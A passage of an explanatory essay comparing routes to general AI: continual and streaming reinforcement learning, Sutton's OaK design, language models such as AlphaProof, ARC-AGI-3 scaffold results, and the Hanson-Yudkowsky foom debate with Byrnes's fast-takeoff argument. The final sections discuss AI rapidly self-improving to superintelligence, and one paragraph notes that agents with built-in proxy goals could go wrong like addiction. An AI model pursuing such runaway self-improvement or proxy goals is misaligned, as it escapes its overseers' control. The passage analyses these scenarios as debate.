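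Later work suggests that resets are one remedy among several. In 2024 Clare Lyle and colleagues found that plasticity loss has several independent causes, and that treating only one of them often isn't enough. In their tests, two common techniques worked well together: layer normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network in a steady range, and weight decay, which keeps the weights small. In 2025 a group that included some of the *Nature* authors found that, in small networks and in networks with layer normalisation, resetting individual weights worked better than resetting whole units.

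Forgetting is a separate problem, and resets could make it worse. A unit that matters only in winter may score very low by August, and the program might then replace it. In Sequoia Capital's summary of the interview, Sutton nevertheless calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. He was more guarded in a lecture at MIT in May. According to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), he said that solutions were beginning to take shape but the field didn't have reliable continual learning yet.

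### Using each moment once

Most deep reinforcement learning programs, including Dreamer, also depend on a replay buffer. An agent that runs for years can't keep enlarging its buffer. In *streaming reinforcement learning*, the agent updates its network after every observation and then throws the observation away.

The basic method is decades old. Let $v(s)$ be the network's estimate of future reward in state $s$. After each step, the agent computes how wrong the estimate was:

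$$\delta_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, v(s_{t+1}) - v(s_t)$$

Suppose the agent expected a total of 10, received a reward of 1, and now expects 8 more. With $\gamma = 1$, the error is $1 + 8 - 10 = -1$, so the first estimate was too high. The agent then updates the weights $\theta$:

$$z_t = \gamma\lambda\, z_{t-1} + \nabla_\theta v(s_t), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\delta_t\, z_t$$

The *eligibility trace* $z_t$ is a fading record of which weights affected recent estimates. The agent uses it to correct estimates from a few moments ago when it encounters a surprise. The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly the record fades, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The trace has one number for each weight, so the memory it needs doesn't grow over time.

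With deep networks this method was usually unstable, because consecutive observations are very similar and a single surprising one can change the weights too much. Mohamed Elsayed, Gautham Vasan and Rupam Mahmood of the University of Alberta addressed this in a 2024 paper, *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works*. They limited the size of each update, rescaled the observations and rewards, added layer normalisation and started the network with most of its weights at zero. With the same settings, their programs learned both Atari games and simulated movement tasks, and needed about as much experience as methods with replay buffers. On tasks with a simulated dog, they achieved the best results of any method without a world model.

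This is good evidence that an agent can learn without storing its past experience. But each network learned a single simulated task with a clear reward, so the results don't show whether a streaming agent would keep its old skills after years of learning new ones.

### OaK: an agent that sets its own problems

Streaming learning fits the larger plan in *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski, 2022), which sets out twelve steps towards a complete agent, to be attempted over five to ten years. The plan requires temporal uniformity, which means that the agent has no special training period. If it learns or plans at all, it does so at every time step.

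The plan begins with surprisingly basic questions. Its first step concerns a model that only multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

$$w^i \leftarrow w^i + \alpha^i\,(y^* - y)\,\tilde{x}^i$$

Here $y$ is the model's output, $y^*$ is the correct output, and $\tilde{x}^i$ is the $i$-th input after rescaling. Engineers usually choose one step size for the whole model. Sutton and his co-authors want the program to learn a separate step size $\alpha^i$ for each weight, so that it can use larger steps for useful inputs than for irrelevant ones. They wrote that even in this simple setting, nobody had definitively established how much rescaling the inputs during learning helps.

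The eleventh step is an architecture called OaK, for "options and knowledge". At MIT, Sutton illustrated it with a video of a baby moving from one toy to another and finding out what each can do. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), from the Alberta institute where Sutton works, divides the process into five stages. For a baby with a rattle on a string, they might go like this:

1. The agent forms a new *feature*, a property of its situation that it computes from simpler ones, such as "the rattle is making a noise".
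2. It sets itself the subproblem of making that feature true. The ordinary reward still counts along the way, so a method that hurts is a bad solution.
3. It learns an *option*, which is a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop. Here the option is to pull the string until the rattle sounds.
4. It learns a model of the option, which predicts where the agent will end up and how much reward it will collect on the way.
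5. It plans with these models, so that one step in a plan can be a whole skill instead of a single muscle movement.

The stages form a loop, because the agent keeps checking what has been useful. If an option never helps in planning, the agent deletes it, along with its subproblem, and tries another feature. New features can build on old ones, so the agent's concepts and skills should become more abstract over time.

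For longer jobs, people had to give V-JEPA 2-AC pictures of the intermediate stages. An OaK agent would invent those stages itself.

OaK could also give the agent much more to learn from. Patel, in *Thoughts on Sutton*, points out that a language model trained only on whether it succeeded learns very little from each attempt, even though an attempt may run to tens of thousands of tokens (pieces of words). Animals clearly learn more from what they observe. In OaK, the agent would do so through its models of options, which can be trained on every outcome, whether or not it brings a reward.

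Several parts of the loop have no adequate algorithm yet. The assessments in this table come from the 2022 plan and Sutton's May 2026 lecture.

| Part of the loop | Sutton's account of it |
|---|---|
| Learning behaviour and estimates of reward | The best understood part, but it needs reliable continual learning in deep networks |
| Creating new features from old ones | An unsolved technical challenge |
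| Setting subproblems | There is a proposal: one for each of the highest-ranked features |
| Learning models of options | Clear in concept, but difficult and little explored |
| Planning with the models | It is unclear how to do this effectively when the models are approximate |

Sutton told his MIT audience that the lack of reliable continual learning was the main reason he couldn't show large-scale examples of OaK. Creating features may be the harder problem. An agent with 1,000 features can combine them in almost 500,000 pairs, most of them useless, and it has to find the good ones without a designer's help. Even so, Sutton thinks the core of such an agent might fit in about five pages of code. If so, nearly everything the agent knows would have to come from experience, whereas people wrote most of Cyc's knowledge by hand.

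### A controller that decides how to learn

Dupoux and colleagues also want agents that learn throughout their lives, but they build in more. In their design, System A learns by observation, System B learns by action, and System M controls which of them learns, from what data, and when. System M monitors signals such as uncertainty and prediction error, and connects or disconnects the other parts accordingly. For example, a child with a new toy might experiment at first, then watch another child when their own attempts stop working.

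System M would also have preferences suited to the agent's surroundings. Human babies like to look at faces, and Dupoux and colleagues note that this amounts to a preference for a dark T shape on a light background. Such a simple rule is easy to build in, and it directs the baby towards the people it can learn most from. Sutton wants nothing specific to any world built into the agent, so an OaK agent would have to discover that faces are worth watching.

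System M could put an agent into something like sleep, disconnecting its senses and muscles while it learns from replayed memories. The Alberta Plan avoids such special phases, although its agent can plan in the background while it acts. BabyCL's results give some support to replay, but streaming reinforcement learning is evidence that it isn't always necessary.

System M doesn't learn during the agent's life. An outer process, modelled on evolution, would design it together with the starting states of the other two systems:

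$$\phi^* = \arg\min_{\phi}\; \mathcal{L}(A_0,\dots,A_K,\; B_0,\dots,B_K)$$

The numbers $\phi$ act as the agent's genes and determine System M and the starting states $A_0$ and $B_0$. Systems A and B then change with experience, reaching $A_K$ and $B_K$ at the end of the agent's life. People design the loss $\mathcal{L}$, which measures how badly the whole life went, so each life gives the outer process only one data point. Dupoux and colleagues estimate that the outer process would need millions of simulated lives, each with millions of data points, or at least a trillion in total.

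They call the design a blueprint and think fully autonomous learners of broad scope are "probably decades away". They also share some of Byrnes's concern. Animals pursue stand-ins for evolutionary success, such as play and exploration, and sometimes develop addictions. An artificial agent with built-in stand-ins could go wrong in a similar way.

### Oak Lab and Ineffable Intelligence

Sutton and Silver, who wrote *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, both now have companies. Sutton announced Oak Lab in July 2026, with Javed as co-founder, after leaving John Carmack's company Keen Technologies. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, says its goal is an agent that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain. The founders told Sequoia Capital that they want a mind with a trillion parameters (adjustable weights) that keeps learning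 and stays coherent. The interview wasn't entirely disinterested, since Sequoia is a venture capital firm and Sutton mentioned that he had talked to the hosts about investing.

The power target is ambitious. If the agent updated all trillion weights ten times a second, 20 watts would allow two trillionths of a joule for each weight update. Today's computers use much more than that just to fetch a number from main memory. Oak Lab would need new hardware, or a method that changes only a small part of the network at a time.

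Silver left Google DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence in London with a similar aim, to build a system that discovers knowledge through its own experience. Both companies are young, and most of what they have made public describes their aims. Their work can't count as evidence for the fourth claim until an agent has learned for a long time in a changing world and kept what it learned.

Sutton seems to have become less satisfied with the available tools. In 2025 he and Silver wrote that existing technology, with the right algorithms, was already a powerful enough foundation for the era of experience. When he announced Oak Lab, he called current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and said they needed "fundamentally new ideas".

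## Language models: broad competence from text, practice and added tools

The most broadly capable AI systems of 2026 are language models, which Sutton and Silver want to move beyond. A single model can write software, prove theorems and work out the rules of an unfamiliar game, although it has neither a lifelong stream of experience nor a hand-written store of facts.

A model like this gets its ability from three sources. It first learns by self-supervised training on human text and images, which developers call *pretraining*. It then practises, through reinforcement learning, on tasks whose results a program can check, such as code that has to pass tests. Finally, the scaffold gives it memory and tools while it works. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its flagship model of September 2026, OpenAI credits years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, but doesn't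 say how much each contributed. Outsiders can see the effect of practice most clearly in mathematics, and the effect of the scaffold most clearly in a set of games called ARC-AGI-3.

### AlphaProof: more proofs from practice than from people

AlphaProof is a Google DeepMind system that applies AlphaZero's method to mathematics. It works in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that software can check line by line. At each point Lean displays a *goal*, which is the statement still to prove, and the system picks a *tactic*, a command that turns the goal into simpler ones. Suppose the goal is that the first $n$ odd numbers add up to $n^2$:

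$$1 + 3 + 5 + \dots + (2n-1) = n^2$$

The induction tactic replaces this with two goals. One is the case $n = 1$, which is $1 = 1$. The other is the step from $k$ to $k+1$, which reduces to $k^2 + (2k+1) = (k+1)^2$. An algebra tactic then proves both.

According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, the part of AlphaProof that writes proofs (the solver) starts as a pretrained language model, which its developers trained further on mathematics, Lean and code. Then it practises:

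1. Another language model, the formaliser, translates problems from ordinary mathematical prose into Lean.
2. The solver searches for a proof, choosing tactics much as AlphaZero chooses moves.
3. Lean checks the result. A correct proof earns a reward of 1, and anything else earns 0.
4. The solver trains on what it found, which puts harder problems within reach.

Silver and Sutton count 100 million proofs that AlphaProof generated through practice, a thousand for each human proof it started with. Machines also produced most of the exercises. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that the formaliser turned about a million written problems, from middle school to olympiad level, into 80 million formal ones. A mistranslated problem can still be useful practice, because Lean can check a proof of it just as well. But people wrote the original problems, and a good choice of problems is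 a kind of mathematical knowledge.

When given a hard problem, AlphaProof can also generate many variants of it and repeat the training loop on only the problem and its variants. This is a limited form of learning during use, and it changes the weights.

In July 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and a geometry program had together solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a silver-medal score. People had first translated the problems into the formal language Lean, and the programs took up to three days to solve some of them, whereas contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

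### Why practice starts from text

Ordinary language models practise on mathematics and code in a similar way, usually without Lean. In a simple version, close to the method that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model in 2025, the model writes several answers to the same question and a program marks each one. Answer $i$ then has the advantage

$$A_i = r_i - \bar r$$

where $r_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\bar r$ is the average over all the answers. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If two answers out of eight are right, the average is 0.25, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

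A network with random weights would have almost no successes to learn from, because random characters practically never form a correct proof. AlphaZero could start from random play because even random moves lead to a result under the rules of the game. Human text gives a language model facts, but it also makes the model good enough to succeed occasionally, so that practice can improve it further.

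### Can a system that began by imitating people discover anything?

Sutton raised a more basic objection in a 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, arguing that language models learn what a person would say instead of what will happen, and that they have no real goal to define what counts as right. He therefore doubts they are a good foundation for learning from experience.

With Silver, Sutton makes a narrower claim. They accept that imitation can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level, but think that imitation "in isolation" probably can't go far beyond people in many important fields. New theorems and scientific breakthroughs lie outside what people currently know, so existing human data can't contain them.

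The usual reply, which Patel gives in *Thoughts on Sutton*, is that imitation is a good start for reinforcement learning. AlphaGo is an encouraging precedent, since it began by imitating human games and still learned to beat the best players.

Mathematics put these views to the test in 2026. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that two AI provers, AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent, each solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam, a notoriously hard competition for undergraduates. AxiomProver and another system, Aristotle, also formalised solutions to open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. (Formalising a solution is not always the same as finding it, because a prover can translate an argument that came from elsewhere.)

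OpenAI has made larger claims. It mentions in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that its model GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture is that if a network of points and links stays in one piece no matter which single link you remove, you can choose a set of closed loops so that every link lies on exactly two of them.

In October 2026, OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of problems at once, according to the newsletter *AI #190*. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* adds that OpenAI warned that results without formal proofs might contain errors. In November, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* mentioned a claimed Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, obtained with Anthropic's model Claude. That claim needs independent checking before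 anyone relies on it. Lean can confirm that each step follows, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the Riemann Hypothesis.

If even a modest share of these results hold up, systems that began by imitating people can discover things nobody knew. That would seriously weaken the view that language models are a dead end for discovery. It would still be compatible with Silver and Sutton's narrower claim, because these systems did not learn by imitation alone. AlphaProof practised against Lean, and OpenAI credits reinforcement learning for part of Astra's ability. A proper test of the narrower claim would give the same open problems to a model trained only on existing text.

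Mathematics is also an unusually favourable field for a system without senses. A new theorem follows from axioms already in the textbooks, so only the search for a proof remains. A chemist who wants to know how a new compound behaves usually has to make it and test it. Silver and Sutton's argument that discovery requires contact with the world is therefore much stronger in chemistry than in number theory.

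### Knowledge of colour without sight

*Symbols and grounding in large language models* (2023) discusses a practical way to study how much sensory contact with the world general competence requires. Researchers can compare the concepts of a system that has grounding with those of one that doesn't. If they find no measurable difference, there is little basis for claiming that grounding matters.

People blind from birth are a natural comparison for vision, since they can learn about colour only from what others tell them. *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, reports that many of them know that red is closer to orange than to green and that colours form a circle. They can also reason about why things have the colours they do. *Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation* (2026) reports that blind and sighted people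 agree more about the colours of bananas and stop signs than about those of manufactured objects whose colour has no function. You would expect this if the knowledge came from conversation, because people have a reason to mention that stop signs are red.

Language can transmit associations that hardly anyone would think to teach. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* that early blind people, like sighted people, judge red to be heavier than yellow, though less strongly. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* adds that blind people may understand complicated sentences better than sighted people, perhaps because they rely more on the words alone.

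*Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* (2025) distinguishes three possible roles for the sensations people re-create when they think about a word. The sensations might be necessary for knowing what the word means, useful but not necessary, or a side effect. The findings on red and yellow suggest that sight is useful but that people can know much about colour without it.

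A model trained only on text lacks the other senses too. In a 2025 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Xu and colleagues compared how language models and people rated about 4,400 words on features such as emotional tone, how strongly people experience something by smell, and how much it involves moving the hands. The models matched people well on features unrelated to the senses, less well on sensory features, and worst on motor ones. Models also trained on images did better on visual features. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, see this approach as a useful way to separate what people learn from language from what they learn through their senses.

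*Contextualized sensorimotor norms* (2026), a follow-up on how the meanings of ambiguous words change with context, describes a complication. Wu, Conde and colleagues trained models further on some of the human ratings, and the models' own ratings improved substantially. The text may already have contained the information, with the extra training only teaching the models to use it, or the ratings may have supplied what was missing. Either way, the improvement came from people's reports of what they sense, without connecting the models to sensors.

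Harnad, who introduced the symbol grounding problem, still thinks that language models have no sensorimotor grounding. In *Language writ large* (2025), he suggests that regularities in human language that appear at very large scale may explain some of the models' apparent understanding.

### Language models in charge of a robot

Poor motor knowledge should matter most when a model has to control a body. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, by Laurente-Ticong, describes a test that the company Artificial Analysis released in November 2026. Nine language models wrote code to control a simulated humanoid robot, while separate software kept it balanced. All nine got full marks for walking through a warehouse without disturbing the packages. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, they put a total of five dishes in the rack, and they got no laundry into the washing machine. Whenever a model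 got a box onto a shelf, the robot had pressed the box between its palms without using its fingers.

This resembles the pattern that Xu and colleagues found in word ratings, but the controls the model was given may be part of the problem. In a separate experiment with real robot arms, Robocurve gave OpenAI's Astra new tools for setting speeds and sending several commands at once. With no change to the model itself, its success at standing three bottles upright rose from 5 attempts out of 10 to all 10, and the typical time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. Poor results with a robot therefore don't show by themselves that a model lacks knowledge of how objects behave.

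### ARC-AGI-3: learning a game by playing it

ARC-AGI-3 avoids this difficulty because the player doesn't need rich sensory input or manual skill. The ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026 as a set of small turn-based games on coloured grids. The player gets no instructions and has to learn from experience in the strict sense, by acting to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning.

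The score compares the number of actions a model needs with a human baseline. To set the baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who finished each level (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). People can solve every game. Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* that no leading model reached 1% at the launch. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7.

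By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%, which puzzled OpenAI because the same model had finished a full-length *Pokémon* game. OpenAI traced much of the problem to the official scaffold. After every action, the scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of dropping them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. Because the score penalises extra actions, OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score only 48%.

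The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's answer that testing every model with one standard scaffold, without each company's own settings, makes the comparison fair. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it with both the standard scaffold and another called the Provider Adapter. The standard scaffold let the model carry forward any notes it wrote, while the Provider Adapter kept the model's reasoning and summarised long histories.

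| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The weights were the same in both columns and the Provider Adapter contained no information about the games, so the gap shows how much the result depends on memory. Astra could learn almost every game when it kept its earlier reasoning, but it often failed when it had to choose what to write down for later. ARC Prize considers that choice part of the test and expects a future general AI to manage it.

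The scaffold doesn't account for all of Astra's improvement over earlier models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, though the two scores came from different scaffolds. The fair comparison is between 7.8% and 62.7%, a gain of about 55 percentage points in about two months.

Astra also learned quickly. With the Provider Adapter, at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI systems, even after those systems could finish the games. This is good evidence that a system with fixed weights can learn from very little interaction. But Astra had already been trained on a vast amount of human writing and had practised on many other tasks, so the result doesn't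 show that learning from scratch is efficient.

How Astra learned is also relevant to the older dispute, because it worked out its own rules within a single game, whereas Cyc's staff wrote the rules for Cyc. Astra wrote compact notes such as `extend8 to3; retract10 to2`, which stood for a series of changes to two coloured mechanisms. In another scaffold, which let it run code, it wrote a program to find its way through a maze, added rules for combat and moving guards, and checked its predictions against what happened.

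Later models have left almost no room for improvement. In ARC Prize's results up to 20 November 2026, GPT-6.2 scores 100.00%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 97.72%. The list doesn't identify the scaffold, but the leading scores apparently come from the more helpful one, because GPT-6 is listed at 99.95%.

Other scaffolds have helped older models too. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.16% officially, finished every level of 25 games when it could search a log of its moves and run scripts it wrote, 734 in all. The result is the software maker's own, and the games appear to be the public ones, whereas the official score comes from hidden games. A small open model that played by writing Python also won ARC Prize's first milestone prize for open-source entries in 2026.

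ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is generally intelligent. ARC Prize's games have fixed goals, and the same action in the same position always has the same result, which makes them much more predictable than a kitchen or a negotiation.

### AlexNot: a small set of priors at a tiny cost

ARC-AGI-2, the previous version of the benchmark, uses static puzzles. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), at least two members of the public solved each puzzle without any training. No two puzzles have the same rule, so a system can't succeed by storing the rules in advance.

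Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), built a solver called AlexNot without any neural network. For each puzzle it looks for a short program that reproduces the examples. The standard way to write such an aim is to minimise

$$L(\text{program}) + L(\text{examples} \mid \text{program})$$

where the first term is the length of the program and the second is the length of the corrections needed to turn its output into the right answer. Suppose every "after" grid is the mirror image of the "before" grid. A program that lists every coloured square needs no corrections but is very long. A program that does nothing is short but needs many corrections. "Mirror the grid" is short and needs none, so it wins.

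AlexNot finds its programs by evolutionary search, changing candidates and keeping the better ones. Hand-written pattern-matchers guide the search, using basic knowledge of the kind Spelke attributes to infants, such as knowledge of movement and counting. The system solved 13.33% of the public puzzles, taking about 30 seconds of processor time and $0.000035 per puzzle. The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24% on a private set at $0.20 per puzzle, over 5,000 times the cost. When Case and Danger combined AlexNot with the winning neural system from 2025, the combination scored 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard.

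Language models score far higher than AlexNot. ARC Prize lists GPT-6.2 at 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and several other models above 90%. Those scores come from a different set of puzzles than AlexNot's, but that difference is very unlikely to explain a gap of about 80 points. A language model is the better choice for anyone who only wants the puzzles solved.

AlexNot's success at such a low cost shows that a little built-in structure can replace a great deal of data and computing. It supports McCarthy's argument for supplying a child machine with basic ideas about objects much more than Lenat's argument for supplying millions of facts. AlexNot also depends on search, which Sutton recommends. However, the test suits it unusually well, because the makers of ARC-AGI deliberately based every rule on the same basic ideas that AlexNot's designers built in. Case and Danger want neural networks and symbolic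 programs to work together, rather than a return to purely symbolic systems. Astra roughly combined the two in this way when it wrote its own maze solver.

### Learning on the job

A language model that masters a game in an afternoon normally retains nothing it learned unless its scaffold saves notes. The main dispute about the fourth claim is now whether a model's weights need to change during use, as Sutton insists.

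*The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay on Dwarkesh Patel's website, argues against fixed weights after first setting out the case for them. According to that case, training is wasteful, perhaps needing a million times more examples than a person, but it happens once and its cost is spread over billions of sessions. The model's ability to learn within a session matters more to users. A new employee may need six months to become useful, so a model whose input could hold six months of work could learn the job without changing its weights.

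A rough calculation suggests that this isn't absurd. Six months of work is about 1,000 hours. Someone who spoke or wrote 150 words a minute throughout would produce 9 million words, or about 12 million tokens, which is twelve times a context of a million tokens. Video of the employee's screen would take up much more space. But a model doesn't have to keep everything in its context, because it can summarise old material, as in OpenAI's experiment, or search a log when it needs something. Strands Agents cites research in which a model with a searchable log scored about as well on ARC-AGI-3 as two specialised scaffolds, using about a fifth as many paid tokens. For a large collection of documents, engineers can add graph-based retrieval.

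The essay argues for changing the weights mainly because a store that keeps growing with every user and every month will become unmanageable. People compress what they learn, which helps them apply it to new cases. Models also tend to do worse as their input gets longer. The essay quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that this can happen when a company trains a model on short inputs and then serves it with long ones. The essay suggests that his remark hints that practice on short tasks may not prepare a model for long ones, but notes that this may be reading too much into it.

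Written notes also have the weakness Turing saw in written rules. A model can note that a customer dislikes phone calls, but much of what an experienced employee knows is hard to put into words. Some of that knowledge may survive in the original conversations, which a long context can include along with the notes. It is less clear that a model can use thousands of old conversations as well as a person uses years of practice.

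The essay also describes the present arrangement as wasteful. It estimates that between 30% and 50% of an AI company's computing goes into serving users, yet little of what the models encounter there improves them. That use is the only source of information about what a particular organisation does and which mistakes the models tend to make.

Changing a model's weights can cause forgetting and loss of plasticity. A model that learned from one company's work could also reveal that company's secrets to another, and the model in use would no longer be the one that safety testers approved. One compromise would be to train a separate copy for each customer, much as AlphaProof trains on variants of a single problem to solve it. This would protect secrets, but the copies wouldn't benefit from each other's experience.

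ARC-AGI-3 is strong evidence that fixed weights are enough when a session is short and the rules stay the same. It provides little evidence about jobs that last for months and change along the way. The best test would be to give the same six months of real work to a model with long notes and to one that updates its weights, then compare how well they do in the seventh month. This would be slow, because many jobs, such as building a business, can't be rehearsed a thousand times in parallel.

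## What each route implies for the speed and shape of capability growth

How fast AI improves, and whether one developer can pull far ahead of the others, depends partly on whether competence comes mostly from a large stock of knowledge or from a good learning method. Somebody has to build up a stock of knowledge, and rivals can copy or buy much of it, whereas the first group to find a good learning method might quickly overtake everyone else. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this on a blog in late 2008, and their posts were later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

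### Hanson and Yudkowsky on content and architecture

Yudkowsky and Hanson debated *foom*, which *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* defines as a rapid increase in one AI's intelligence caused by the AI repeatedly improving itself. Yudkowsky thought this might take weeks or even hours. Hanson mainly objected to the idea that it would happen in one place. According to a summary in the book, Hanson thought there was less than a 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, while Yudkowsky thought the chance was over 10%.

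Hanson distinguished a system's *content* (its small, modular features) from its *architecture* (its most important and least modular ones). If AI systems improve mainly by gaining content, and most developers follow common standards that let them share it, the whole industry might grow very quickly, but it would be hard for one project to get far ahead.

Hanson defended Cyc in a post called "I Heart Cyc". Lenat had concluded from Eurisko that AI systems learn slowly mainly because they know so little. Hanson found this plausible, and pointed out that if architecture matters less than people think, better architecture is less likely to cause a foom. He admitted that Cyc held only a small fraction of common sense and that it gave little reason to expect human-level AI soon.

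Yudkowsky replied that Cyc contained almost no knowledge. He proposed testing a program by replacing every English name in it with a random string and seeing what it could still do. A chess program would play as well as before, but Cyc would be left with little beyond some simple mathematics. Hanson answered that replacing every word a person hears with a random string would also leave that person unable to converse. That's true, but the person could still recognise a cup and pick it up, so the test does identify something Cyc lacked.

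Hanson also cited the history of Douglas Engelbart's team, which built early versions of the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in the 1960s, aiming to use better tools to make still better ones. The team had a head start of many years, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

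Yudkowsky thought an AI would differ from Engelbart's team because it could rewrite the algorithms it thinks with. He compared this to reinvesting the interest on a bond. If you spend the interest, your total return $y$ grows in a straight line. If you reinvest it, the growth depends on what you already have:

$$y = m\,t \qquad \text{becomes} \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = m\,y, \quad \text{so} \quad y = e^{mt}$$

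Here $t$ is time and $m$ is a constant. Yudkowsky used the equation to explain why a new feedback loop might break past trends, though he didn't think one this simple could describe a real self-improving AI. Hanson replied that you can get any explosion you like by picking two things that speed each other up and leaving out diminishing returns. In practice, he argued, dozens of factors change together, including several such loops, and the result is usually ordinary exponential growth. He calculated that even twenty insights that each doubled a system's power would multiply that power by only about a million, which he considered nowhere near enough.

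Language models have since counted against both Hanson and Yudkowsky. Hanson called it "pure fantasy" that feeding raw data into the right architecture could produce human-level intelligence, and he predicted that AI would be able to use Cyc well before it could use ordinary human writing. That prediction was clearly wrong. Yudkowsky had also dismissed neural networks, and had argued that developers who didn't understand intelligence had no right to expect their systems to work.

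Hanson's error about Cyc weakens his view of growth less than it might seem to, because he also told Yudkowsky that a successful AI would have to inherit much of what humanity already knows. Language models do this by learning from text, which holds far more content than Cyc did, and several companies have that text.

### Byrnes's case for a sudden jump

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, defends a version of foom that doesn't depend on an AI improving itself. He thinks there is a fairly simple core of intelligence that language models lack. His evidence is the human cortex, which he describes as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts out random. People with this one brain design invented farming, science and computers, although evolution hadn't prepared them for any of these.

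A system with such a core could learn a new job by doing it. Byrnes gives the example of running a restaurant. A company that wanted a language model to run one might collect thousands of emails from successful owners, or build a simulated restaurant for it to practise in, though human owners need neither. Collecting such data can be slow and expensive, and sometimes the data don't exist.

Byrnes expects progress to be very fast once a system of this kind does anything impressive. He guesses that it would take up to 30 person-years of further research, and up to two years, to reach *superintelligence*, by which he means an AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. Training might need a thousandth of the computation that GPT-4 used in 2022. He explains his reasoning with a formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom:

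$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

The speed at which a system improves is optimization power, the effort that goes into improving it, divided by recalcitrance, how hard it is to improve. Most people who expect a fast takeoff think that AI researchers will make optimization power enormous. Byrnes thinks that recalcitrance will be low, so a small team would be enough.

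Byrnes compares this to AlphaZero. It takes a lot of work to get a program that starts from scratch to the level of a skilled player, but little more to get it far beyond human level. A language model reaches human level sooner by imitating text, but Byrnes thinks it is unclear how to take it much further than what people already know. The new theorems of 2026, if they hold up, weaken that contrast.

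In the most detailed reply to the essay, a commenter accepts that a better kind of AI may exist but expects it to arrive gradually. Developers would first build a weak or inefficient version and combine it with language models, which would smooth the transition. The new kind of AI would also run first on very large computers. More than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming computer, somebody with a much bigger cluster would have automated large parts of AI research. The commenter adds that a simple core doesn't imply quick development. A 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, but that core took years of research to develop.

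The same commenter measured the AlphaZero comparison in standard deviations (SD) of human ability at Go. A skilled player is perhaps 2 SD above the median, and a strongly superhuman program about 7.5 SD above it. The commenter estimates that AlphaZero gains 2 to 4 SD from ten times as much computation, so gaining the 5.5 SD between those levels takes roughly 30 to 300 times as much. For AI in general, the commenter expects each tenfold increase to add only about 1.2 SD when systems match the best people. At that rate, the same 5.5 SD gain would take nearly 40,000 times as much computation.

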